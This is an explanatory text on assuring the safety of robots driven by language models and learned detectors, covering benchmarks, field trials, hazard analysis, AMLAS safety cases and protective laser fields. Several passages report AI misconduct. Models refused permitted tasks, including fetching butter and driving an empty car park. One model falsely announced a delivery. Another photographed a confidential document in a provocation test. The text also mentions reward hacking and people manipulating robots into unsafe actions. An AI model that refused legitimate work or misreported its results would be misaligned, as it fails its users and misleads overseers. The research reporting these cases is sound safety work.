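A plan that covers only a second of movement is far too short for an errand, so many robots use two models. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement used by companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind. A language model, the "orchestrator", plans, reasons and interacts with people, and a vision-language-action model, the "executor", turns each step of the plan into gripper positions and joint angles. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 is built this way.

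The main reason for the split is speed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. The general-purpose models they tested at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds. At top speed, the cart would roll 3.75 to 7.5 m between decisions. The same models did much better when they sent only forward, sideways and turning speeds to a pretrained walking policy.

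Engineers still have to decide what the robot does while the slow model computes. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) addressed this problem when connecting general-purpose models to a Toyota Corolla in a car park. In an early version, the model drew a path on the camera image. During one test, the car moved 2.4 m before the path arrived, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car had already passed the point where the turn began. In the final version, the model sets a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. A new command replaces the old one immediately, the car brakes when a command runs out, and each camera image comes with its age. Braking when a command runs out is a simple protection against a model that stops responding, but at the 3.5 m/s limit the car can travel 17.5 m during the shortest permitted command.

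The upper model also needs information about how well the lower one is performing. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model for a robot arm, on 40 simulated kitchen tasks. The supervisor could accept, change or replace each proposed movement. Every supervised combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, among the strongest models in the study, did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good movements too often. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of these. A supervisor is therefore useful mainly where the lower model fails, and an engineer who adds one has to check how often it interferes when nothing is wrong.

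### Navigation models for different robots

A robot with legs can't use commands given as wheel speeds. Navigation models therefore output points on the floor, which each robot's own controller turns into wheel speeds or footsteps. Developers can then pool recordings from many kinds of robot, because a path around a pallet looks much the same whichever robot took it.

In *GN0* (2026), the planning prompt gives a general-purpose model the instruction and four images: the current camera view, a mosaic of up to 16 earlier views, a map of the scene from above, and a second map that marks where the robot can drive. The model returns 13 points on the second map for the robot's current position and 12 future positions. Each coordinate is a number from 0 to 999, so one unit is 2 cm on a map 20 m wide. An engineer can draw these points on the map and test them for collisions before the robot moves.

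However, a route given as points on the floor doesn't account for the robot's size or how it moves. A gap that a delivery robot fits through may be too narrow for a wider cart, and only a robot with legs can follow a route up a staircase. Pooling data from different robots can also reduce accuracy on a single machine, as it did with Idealworks' two-vehicle policy.

### Planning a drive on Mars

In December 2025 NASA used a general-purpose model to choose the waypoints for two drives of the Perseverance rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover by remote control. People normally study the terrain and choose waypoints no more than about 100 m apart, and the rover's navigation software, ENav, finds the way between them. ENav has driven most of Perseverance's journey (*Learning to Drive on Mars*, 2026), so only the use of a model to choose waypoints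 was new.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude then examined orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised the waypoints several times and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model also used slope data and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.

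Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They used the simulation to test whether the commands were compatible with the flight software, predict the rover's positions and check the route for hazards. They also reviewed the plan and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers split the route into shorter segments there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

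Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. JPL says the model, Claude, worked from the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures that led engineers to correct its plan. If Anthropic is right, the engineers' review made up for information the model lacked, which better reasoning could not have supplied.

The engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but the two drives can't confirm this because there were no matching drives planned by people to compare them with. The arrangement is safe mostly because it is slow. While the rover is parked, people have time to simulate and review the entire plan. A warehouse could check a cart's route in the same way before the cart sets off, but it couldn't check in advance how the cart would respond to a worker who appears halfway.

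### Unfamiliar homes and a working shop

In a home or a shop, a robot has less time and faces more variety. The company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that, across three kitchens and three bedrooms, two types of robot consistently succeeded in each home at putting items in drawers, laundry in baskets and dishes in sinks. The company ran its controlled comparisons in mock rooms and found that the results there were representative of those in the real homes.

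π0.5 shows a gain from generality, because no hand-written program could do these jobs in a kitchen its programmers had never seen. But three homes are too few to show that it is reliable, since a robot that fails in a third of homes would still succeed in three in a row about 30% of the time.

AGIBOT, the Chinese company that shipped the most humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, ran a longer and more public trial. On 2 November 2026, six of its G2 humanoids began a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store that was open to customers and streamed live on video. In Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), Ren Guanghui, a vice president at the company's research centre, said that factories are relatively fixed, while in a shop one robot restocking a shelf may block another collecting an order. The company also invited inspectors to make the work difficult, and some put obstacles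 in the robots' way or shook a container while a robot was picking up food, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

The robots used the two-level design. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), describes a planning system, Genie Master, above an action model, GO-3 Preview. When a movement fails, the action model returns the result to the planner, which can change its approach. For instance, if something hides a small hook from the main camera, the system can store a rule to use the wrist camera in such cases, and other robots can apply it the next day. AGIBOT also retrains the action model on records of such corrections. Both methods may improve the robots, but they also change the shop's software after it has been tested.

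By AGIBOT's count the six robots completed 1,730 tasks:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Clearing tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings make up two-fifths of the total and require little or no handling of objects. The average is 12 tasks per robot per hour.

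Four of the six robots passed the company's assessment, though passing didn't mean a robot had finished the shift without help. The robot that served hot food passed although it occasionally dropped a corn cob. The shelf-stocking robot failed because it seldom acted without prompting and couldn't keep pace with the shop. The cleaning robot failed after it found a full bin during the night, left its route and wandered out of the shop. Xinzhiyuan reports that it had also thrown away a customer's food as rubbish.

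Ren said that AGIBOT recorded how often people took over from the robots. That would be the best measure of autonomy, but the results the company announced cover tasks and customers. No human manager was present from 10 p.m. to 6:55 a.m., but TechSpot points out that it is unclear from the account it relied on whether the robots needed charging, maintenance or human assistance. A success rate also can't be calculated from a task count without the number of attempts.

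AGIBOT did publish a success rate for an earlier trial in a tablet factory. AGIBOT (2026) reports that in June 2026 its robots performed 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours on a quality-inspection line, with 99.99% success. That is roughly a thousand tasks an hour and about six failures in total. The two trials suggest that a robot's surroundings matter a great deal, since the company's robots worked almost without error on a fixed production line, while one walked out of a shop because a bin was full. Most buyers don't yet use humanoids for either kind of work. According to a Counterpoint market report cited by Gasgoo, manufacturing and logistics together accounted for only 18% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.

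### Testing the planner's judgement

A robot may fail a task because it plans badly or because its gripper is clumsy. Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, rules out the second cause by using a robot without arms. The robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot 4, already maps rooms and avoids obstacles with conventional software. A language model receives pictures and a map, then picks one action at a time, such as driving to a coordinate, taking a photo or sending a message. The full task is to deliver butter to someone in another room, and Sharrock and colleagues also tested parts of it separately.

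Each of six models attempted each task five times. Three people who were unfamiliar with the tasks and the building did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools.

| Task | Best model on that task | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
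| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into moves of at most 4 m | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole job within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 40%, compared with 95% for people. The models did worst where success depended on another person. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1's 60% in the route-planning task overstates its ability, because it kept choosing targets on the far side of walls and its failed attempts to reach them happened to carry the robot round the corner.

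Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the orchestrator that Google DeepMind trained specifically for robots, averaged a 27% success rate. The researchers conclude that such training does not improve practical judgement. The evidence is thin, because the gap between 27% and 40% is a difference of only 4 successes in 30 runs (8 versus 12).

Models have improved since then, although later tests used different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested models on eleven navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, including mazes, searches and returning to the start from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 out of 100 at best, and the newer Mythos Preview scored 54. A compass reading helped every model, while a coloured overlay showing distances helped little and slightly hurt the stronger ones. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem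 is losing track of where they are and which way they face. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once on a longer course that they had to plan entirely from a map, even after 20 practice runs.

The failures looked similar on a real four-legged robot. None of the models tested could complete one loop of the office corridors from camera images alone. Opus 4.6 treated a bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a marker on the screen, then steered the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door that reflected its target, and the researchers had to stop the robot.

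The Corolla tests of September 2026 show the fastest progress. Each model had up to three attempts at driving through a 127 m corridor of cones with three turns, with a safety driver ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra got about halfway on its first attempt and finished on its second, in 4 minutes 44 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45% of the course on its third attempt, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. As far as the researchers know, none of these models had any training specific to driving. Chat models that can drive a real car around a marked course are a recent development, although a teenager could drive such a course in under a minute. One session per model is too little to rank them.

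The two weakest models described their mistakes accurately between attempts but then drove much as before. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model will avoid an error it has correctly explained.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A general-purpose model can fail at its task, as a narrow component can, but it can also competently carry out the wrong task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes part of the problem to ordinary language, which leaves out physical limits that the speaker takes for granted. For example, a person who asks a robot for butter won't add that it has wheels and should avoid stairs. During the development of Butter-Bench, a model steered the robot down a staircase. After the researchers told the model about the wheels, it began to avoid stairs but often mistook them for ramps. Once, it drove closer to take a warning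 picture and went over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can write down every such limit for a more complex robot.

A robot can also misinterpret the purpose of its task. The cleaning robot in Shanghai was supposed to clear tables, but it threw away food, applying a correct movement to the wrong object. The cart could similarly treat a customer's returned goods as waste, with no collision or unusual motion for a safety scanner to detect.

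The survey's second concern is that the same command can have different consequences in different situations. Suppose the model sends the cart a command to drive forward at 1.5 m/s for two seconds. The cart covers 3 m and then needs about 1.6 m to stop, so the command is safe with 5 m of clear floor and dangerous with 4 m. A geometric check can catch this hazard, which depends only on distance and speed, but it can't catch the hazard of a cart parking in front of a fire exit. The cart can drive there slowly over empty floor and stop gently, and it is dangerous only because people may need the door to escape.

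A robot should refuse some instructions, such as a worker's request that the cart carry a colleague or take a load through an area full of visitors, which lies outside its operating domain. Current models refuse inconsistently. Ramabadran and colleagues cite a test called RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. In their own work, the same model refused to drive the Corolla round an empty car park until they reworded the task and changed how the tools reported their results. Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although the task didn't require any. An engineer therefore can't treat a model's refusals as a safety function, since a change of wording unrelated to danger may switch them on or off. People have also manipulated robots controlled by language models into unsafe physical actions.

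An instruction can be harmful without involving force. In a test that Andon Labs designed to provoke misconduct, Claude Opus 4.1 took and sent a photo of a colleague's open laptop, which showed a document marked confidential. Sharrock and colleagues suspect that the model did not recognise what the document was. The task took a short drive and a photo, the same actions the robot needed to find the butter.

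A model that recognises the danger may still not have a safe way to abandon the task. The survey mentions legged robots that may fall when they stop, and robots that may be bearing a load or touching a person, so refusing halfway through a lift can be riskier than refusing before it. The problem is easier for the cart, and an engineer can simplify it further by letting the model choose only from a list of approved destinations, which excludes the fire exit, while the grid search and the safety scanner handle the driving. The model could still send the wrong crate to an approved destination, and the consequences would depend on what is in the crate.

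## Turning hazards into requirements for a learned component

In a hazard analysis, engineers systematically identify the whole robot's hazards, trace each one to the component that could cause it, and write a rule that anyone can check. One such rule keeps the fire exit off the cart's list of destinations. For a learned component, writing the rule is the hardest step. There is no written specification to start from, so the engineer has to set a number, such as the largest share of people the detector may miss. A badly chosen number can look strict and still allow the accident the engineer wanted to prevent.

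### From the operating domain to a requirement

The operating domain comes first because it determines which situations the analysis has to cover. The cart's domain excludes children and wet floors, but it includes trained adults who kneel, crouch behind a pallet or carry a box that hides half their body. Engineers who forget postures here will probably leave them out of the requirement and later out of the test images.

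The next step is to list the hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "too much" to each of the robot's functions. For the function of stopping for a person, the resulting hazards are that the cart doesn't stop, stops too late or brakes when nobody is there. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team examines the commands that one part of a system gives another and identifies when each command would be dangerous even if every part works. Researchers have used STPA to derive requirements for learned perception, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025).

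The team then traces each hazard to the components that could cause it. For the cart, part of the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause in a learned component | What the engineer can require |
|---|---|---|
| The cart hits a person | The detector misses someone in its path | A limit on missed encounters |
| The cart squeezes past a kneeling worker | The detector labels the worker as a pallet | A limit on this particular mix-up |
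| The load slides off in a sudden stop | The detector reports a person who isn't there | A limit on false alarms per hour |
| The cart blocks a fire exit | The instruction-following model picks the spot | An approved list of destinations |

The model needs no requirement for the fire exit, because the approved list works whatever the model outputs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) recommends taking such backups into account early, since engineers can then demand less of the learned component. It also counts the contribution of human supervisors, while allowing for people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

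Their example of a self-driving car shows how a requirement becomes measurable. At 50 m from a crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. To meet this requirement, the network must draw boxes at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box around the whole pedestrian. It must also detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and do so whatever the person's pose. The kneeling worker needs the pose requirement, but it contains no figure, so the cart's engineer would have to set one for each posture.

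### Faults and insufficiencies

A fault occurs when something breaks, such as when a camera cable works loose or a memory chip corrupts a number. With an insufficiency, everything works as built but the result is still wrong. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. For example, the cart's detector may be weak at recognising people in low postures. This insufficiency is harmless until a triggering condition occurs, such as a worker kneeling in the cart's path.

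Hand-written software has insufficiencies too. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard's methods to a conventional trajectory planner, examining aspects such as its operating domain, its boundary values and the dependencies between its functions. Engineers can find many of that planner's weaknesses by reading its rules and equations, but a network's weaknesses usually appear only when someone tries an input that triggers them.

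In learned components, insufficiencies also cause far more errors than hardware faults do. A detector that misses a person in 5% of frames makes an error every two seconds while someone is in view, whereas hardware that meets performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Repairs don't prevent these misses, and neither does a second computer running the same network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. If it misses the kneeling worker in one image, it will miss the worker every time it receives that image, on every cart in the fleet.

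This raises the question of what a failure rate means for such a component. Aircraft engineers normally give failure probabilities only to hardware, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out of software. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that a network can have a failure probability as well:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Since e(x) is fixed for each input, the only randomness is in which inputs the surroundings produce. The same detector can therefore have a different failure rate in each warehouse, and a rate measured in one building applies to another only if people there move and dress in much the same way.

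The figures for performance levels apply to faults, so using level d's limit for perception errors is an analogy. The limit is still a reasonable target, because a collision injures a worker just as badly whether a wire broke or the detector mistook the worker for a pallet. However, the usual ways of meeting it, such as reliable parts and duplicate circuits, do not correct an insufficiency.

### How often the cart may miss a person

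Suppose people cross the cart's path 20 times an hour, and the target is fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours. A million hours contain 20 million encounters, so the detector may miss fewer than 5 in 100 million. (This treats every miss as dangerous, although many people would step aside.)

Suppose also that the camera takes ten frames of each person before the cart has to brake, and that a detection in any one of them is enough to stop the cart. Ten frames take a second, and at top speed the cart travels 1.5 m in that time. The detector therefore has to work from about 3.1 m away, which is the 1.5 m plus the stopping distance.

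If the detector misses a person in 5% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of missing them in all ten frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, which is half a million times better than the target. But if one encounter in 10,000 involves a posture that the detector misses in every frame, then at 20 encounters an hour it would miss a person entirely twice every 1,000 hours.

| Case | Missed encounters | Dangerous misses per million hours |
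|---|---|---|
| Target | fewer than 5 in 100 million | fewer than 1 |
| Independent errors only | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.000002 |
| One encounter in 10,000 missed in every frame | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |

The rare posture puts the cart 2,000 times over the limit but raises the average miss rate per frame only from 5% to about 5.01%. An engineer who measured accuracy frame by frame could not tell the two detectors apart. Moving the unchanged cart to a warehouse where staff kneel ten times as often would raise its misses to 20 per 1,000 hours.

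The one in 10,000 figure is an assumption, but misses do tend to persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that lasting features of an object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector finds it. The paper's tracking method therefore gives each object a hidden state, detectable or undetectable, and sets the chance of detection to zero while the object is undetectable.

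Posture is one such feature. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) reports tests on 968 simulated people, rendered standing and in rarer postures such as crouching. The detector found fewer people in the rare postures, and their smaller size in the image didn't fully explain the loss. A second detector, OWLv2, had a detection rate 14.7 percentage points lower for the rare postures, and 10 points lower when the researchers compared people of equal height in the image. These results don't prove that a detector would miss any posture in every frame. The study also found that people in the rare postures are less likely to remain in the data after annotation, so a data set can lack the examples that would reveal the weakness.

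A different sensor may have similar problems. In *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021), programs that detect people using a laser scanner mounted near the floor did poorly in a scene with people sitting and kneeling, although this was partly because pushcarts and forks blocked the scanner's view.

### Requirements for sequences of frames

A single missed frame seldom hurts anyone, so some engineers write requirements for sequences of frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking a detected object through brief gaps but loses it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, sets a requirement for sequences of five frames at ten frames a second.

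Pai shows how to get from a target for the whole system to a figure for single images. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes 12 images in the time available, and a simple rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. With a miss rate of p per image and independent errors, the probability of this is

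P(failure) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 operations. A network that is wrong in one image out of ten would apparently be good enough.

The confirmation rule matters as much as the network. If the warehouse cart needed detections in 6 of its 10 frames to avoid false alarms, it would miss about 6 encounters in 100,000, even if errors were independent between frames. That is more than a thousand times the limit, which the same detector met easily when one detection was enough.

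Pai acknowledges that successive video images aren't independent and assumes independence only to set the requirement, never to verify it. This restriction is essential because, in the cart example, a detector can meet the figure for single images and still miss the same person from start to finish. Testers also have to check the original target on complete approaches to a sign. Pai calls the requirements too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

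### The York method, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York combined these steps into a procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages and produces 34 documents, and engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS covers only the learned component and applies mainly to supervised learning. A companion procedure, SACE, covers the whole system in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

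AMLAS begins with scoping, in which engineers decide which of the whole robot's safety requirements the component must help to meet, without yet mentioning networks or accuracy. The cart's detector might have to "report any person in the cart's path in time for it to stop". AMLAS relies on the robot's requirements being correct, so a hazard that the earlier analysis missed can remain undetected.

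In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the network copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training examples. Experts then review the required figures, or engineers simulate a robot whose component meets them exactly and check whether it is safe. For the cart, they could simulate a detector that misses people in 5% of frames, first with the misses scattered at random and then with them concentrated on a few people. The second simulation would show that the 5% figure is inadequate before anyone trained a network.

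The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images for the cart come from a camera at the cart's height, and accurate labels mark the whole of a half-hidden worker. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of concealment make 16,856 combinations. Engineers must find the combinations that have no images and justify each gap. They also divide the data into three sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The people who collect the verification set try to make the network fail. They hide the images from the developers, who might otherwise correct the network's errors on those images without fixing the underlying weakness.

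In the fourth stage, model learning, developers train several candidate networks and log their reasons for choosing one. After a failed test, they often have to return to the data, for example to collect more sunny images if the errors cluster in bright sunlight.

In the fifth stage, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers verify the network against every safety requirement, by testing, mathematical proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the evidence must relate to real conditions. For example, a proof that the output stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

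During deployment, the last stage, engineers test the component in the whole robot and monitor whether the assumptions behind it, such as good lighting, hold. They also predict the network's errors and design the robot to tolerate them. One example in the guidance is a pedestrian detector that can't achieve its required 80% accuracy in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. This compensates for intermittent errors, but not for a person the detector misses in every frame.

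AMLAS sets no pass thresholds, so the acceptable risk has to come from standards, existing systems or experts. A team can complete all 34 documents for a detector that is unsafe to rely on. AMLAS is useful mainly because the team records each judgement in writing, so others can dispute it.

### Assuring a policy that learns by trial and error

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labelled examples to check, and a single action is seldom right or wrong on its own. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure for such policies in a version called AMLAS-RL. Scoping stays the same, but the requirements in the second stage apply to sequences of actions. If the policy controls the whole vehicle, these requirements can be identical to the vehicle's own. Engineers also mark which requirements conflict with reaching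 the goal, because the reward will have to balance them against it.

The third stage changes most. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets, and the four criteria for data apply mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating domain. Developers record the reward function in their log. Verifiers look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through unintended behaviour. After deployment, engineers log sequences of states as well as single wrong outputs, because the cause of a collision may occur many steps earlier.

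Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in zones that could damage the goods. The limit on collisions comes from the hazard to people who have to retrieve a damaged vehicle. The developers tested the policy in 1,000 random trials. The verifiers ran 500 more, then another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle.

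| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The failure on reaching the goal is weak evidence, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or less in about a quarter of such tests. The requirement for unsafe zones is that the vehicle never spends more than 20 steps in them, but the tests measured an average. Many missions could have exceeded the limit even with an average of 15.9, so even the developers' tests don't show that the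 policy met this requirement.

The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials and checked it with the program PRISM. The results agreed with the random tests. One of the printed formulas for this check requires a collision in at least 60% of missions, because it has the code for a collision instead of the code for reaching the goal. The reported results fit the intended formula, so the error is probably only in the paper. It still supports Hawkins and colleagues' rule that engineers justify every translation of a requirement into formal language.

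### Joining claims to evidence in a safety case

The documents from AMLAS are used to build a safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues define as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case: claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, which consists of facts such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

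For the cart, the claim might be that the detector misses fewer than 5 in 100 million encounters within the operating domain. The evidence is a test in which it found people in 95% of frames. The argument connecting them is that each encounter has ten frames and that errors in different frames are independent. Once an engineer writes this down, a reviewer can see that the claim depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, and that there is no evidence that they are. The engineer could then replace the argument with separate claims for standing, crouching and kneeling people, each with its own tests on whole encounters.

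Conventional safety cases depend on precise specifications, known failure modes and a design that stays fixed after approval. Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, undermine all three. Developers discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, and they often have no agreed right answer to test it against. If the cart takes its instructions through another company's model, that company may update the model without telling the warehouse, and the safety case would then no longer match the system in use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), another paper from York, notes that safety cases for narrow models are well studied, but gaps remain for general-purpose models in safety-critical products.

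In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what it would take for autonomous AI systems to reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps in assurance to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument. They propose extensions to conventional methods, but expect these to only partly close the gaps, even when combined.

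The cart's case has several sources of uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap", from an earlier paper by Burton and others, for the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements cover. The cart's engineers want it to stop for people, but they can only specify detection rates for the postures they have thought of. The evidence is also uncertain, because the test images may under-represent the same postures as the training images. And the argument can go out of date when the warehouse changes its shelving or work clothes.

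More testing reduces some of this uncertainty, but supporting a claim of 5 in 100 million takes an enormous number of encounters. The engineer can also change the design so that the requirement on the detector is less strict. If a separate device failed to stop the cart in only one in 10,000 of the encounters that the detector missed, and its failures were unrelated to posture, the 2,000 dangerous misses per million hours would fall to 0.2.

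## Keeping a separate safety layer around the learned component

A safety layer is a simpler, separately checked system that can override or limit the learned component. On a warehouse cart, it is usually a laser scanner connected to the brakes, which stops the cart when anything enters a set area of floor. The cart stops for a kneeling worker even if the person detector mislabels the worker, so an engineer who has shown that the layer works doesn't need to know how often the detector is wrong. The layer protects only against hazards that it can sense and that its response removes.

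### The scanner's protective field

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of light and measures how long each takes to return, about 11 billionths of a second for an object 1.6 m away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a flat plane, and the engineer marks part of that plane as the protective field. If the scanner finds an object there, it signals the vehicle to stop. According to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the scanner maker SICK, earlier vehicles relied on bump strips. These react only to contact, so the vehicles had to drive slowly enough to stop without injuring anyone they touched. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks, uses the term "virtual bumper" for the contactless version. A safety function that relies on a laser scanner can reach performance level d at most.

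The field must be at least as long as the cart's stopping distance, about 1.6 m at top speed. Engineers then add allowances for measurement errors. SICK's *Operating Instructions outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), a scanner manual, requires another 35 cm if a retroreflector (a surface that sends light back towards its source) is within 6 m of the field. That would lengthen the cart's field to about 1.9 m. A vehicle with no clearance above the floor also needs a longer field to protect people's toes, because the scanner generally detects a leg above the foot.

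None of these figures includes the person's own movement. The manual counts only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that the person recognises the danger and stands still. For fixed machines, engineers assume that the person keeps moving. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) adds the distance that someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers before the machine stops. A person walking towards the cart at that speed would cover 2.9 m in the 1.8 s it takes to stop from top speed.

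| Cart's speed | Stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Field needed if the person keeps walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 2.9 m | 4.5 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 1.6 m |

If the cart had only the 1.6 m field, a person who kept walking without looking up would collide with it about half a second after entering the field, while it was still moving at almost 1.3 m/s. It is reasonable to expect trained adults who are paying attention to stand still, but less reasonable to expect it of someone carrying a box that blocks their view. At 0.5 m/s, the 1.6 m field is long enough even for a person who doesn't stop (last row of the table), so an engineer could limit the cart to that speed in aisles where people often carry large boxes.

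Many vehicles measure their own speed and switch between protective fields of different lengths. Engineers can also add a longer warning field, where an object only makes the vehicle slow down, so that objects rarely reach the protective field. Engineers can set any of these fields incorrectly. DGUV's study of laser scanners on mobile machines started from the observation that the fields sometimes have the wrong dimensions in practice.

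### Switching to a simple controller

The scanner and brakes are an example of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully check with a simple one that engineers have verified. A safety check switches between them, as shown in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the high-performance controller's features.

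Sorting a list of numbers illustrates the principle. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same numbers. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list again. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, and the slow program sets a limit on how long the sorting can take.

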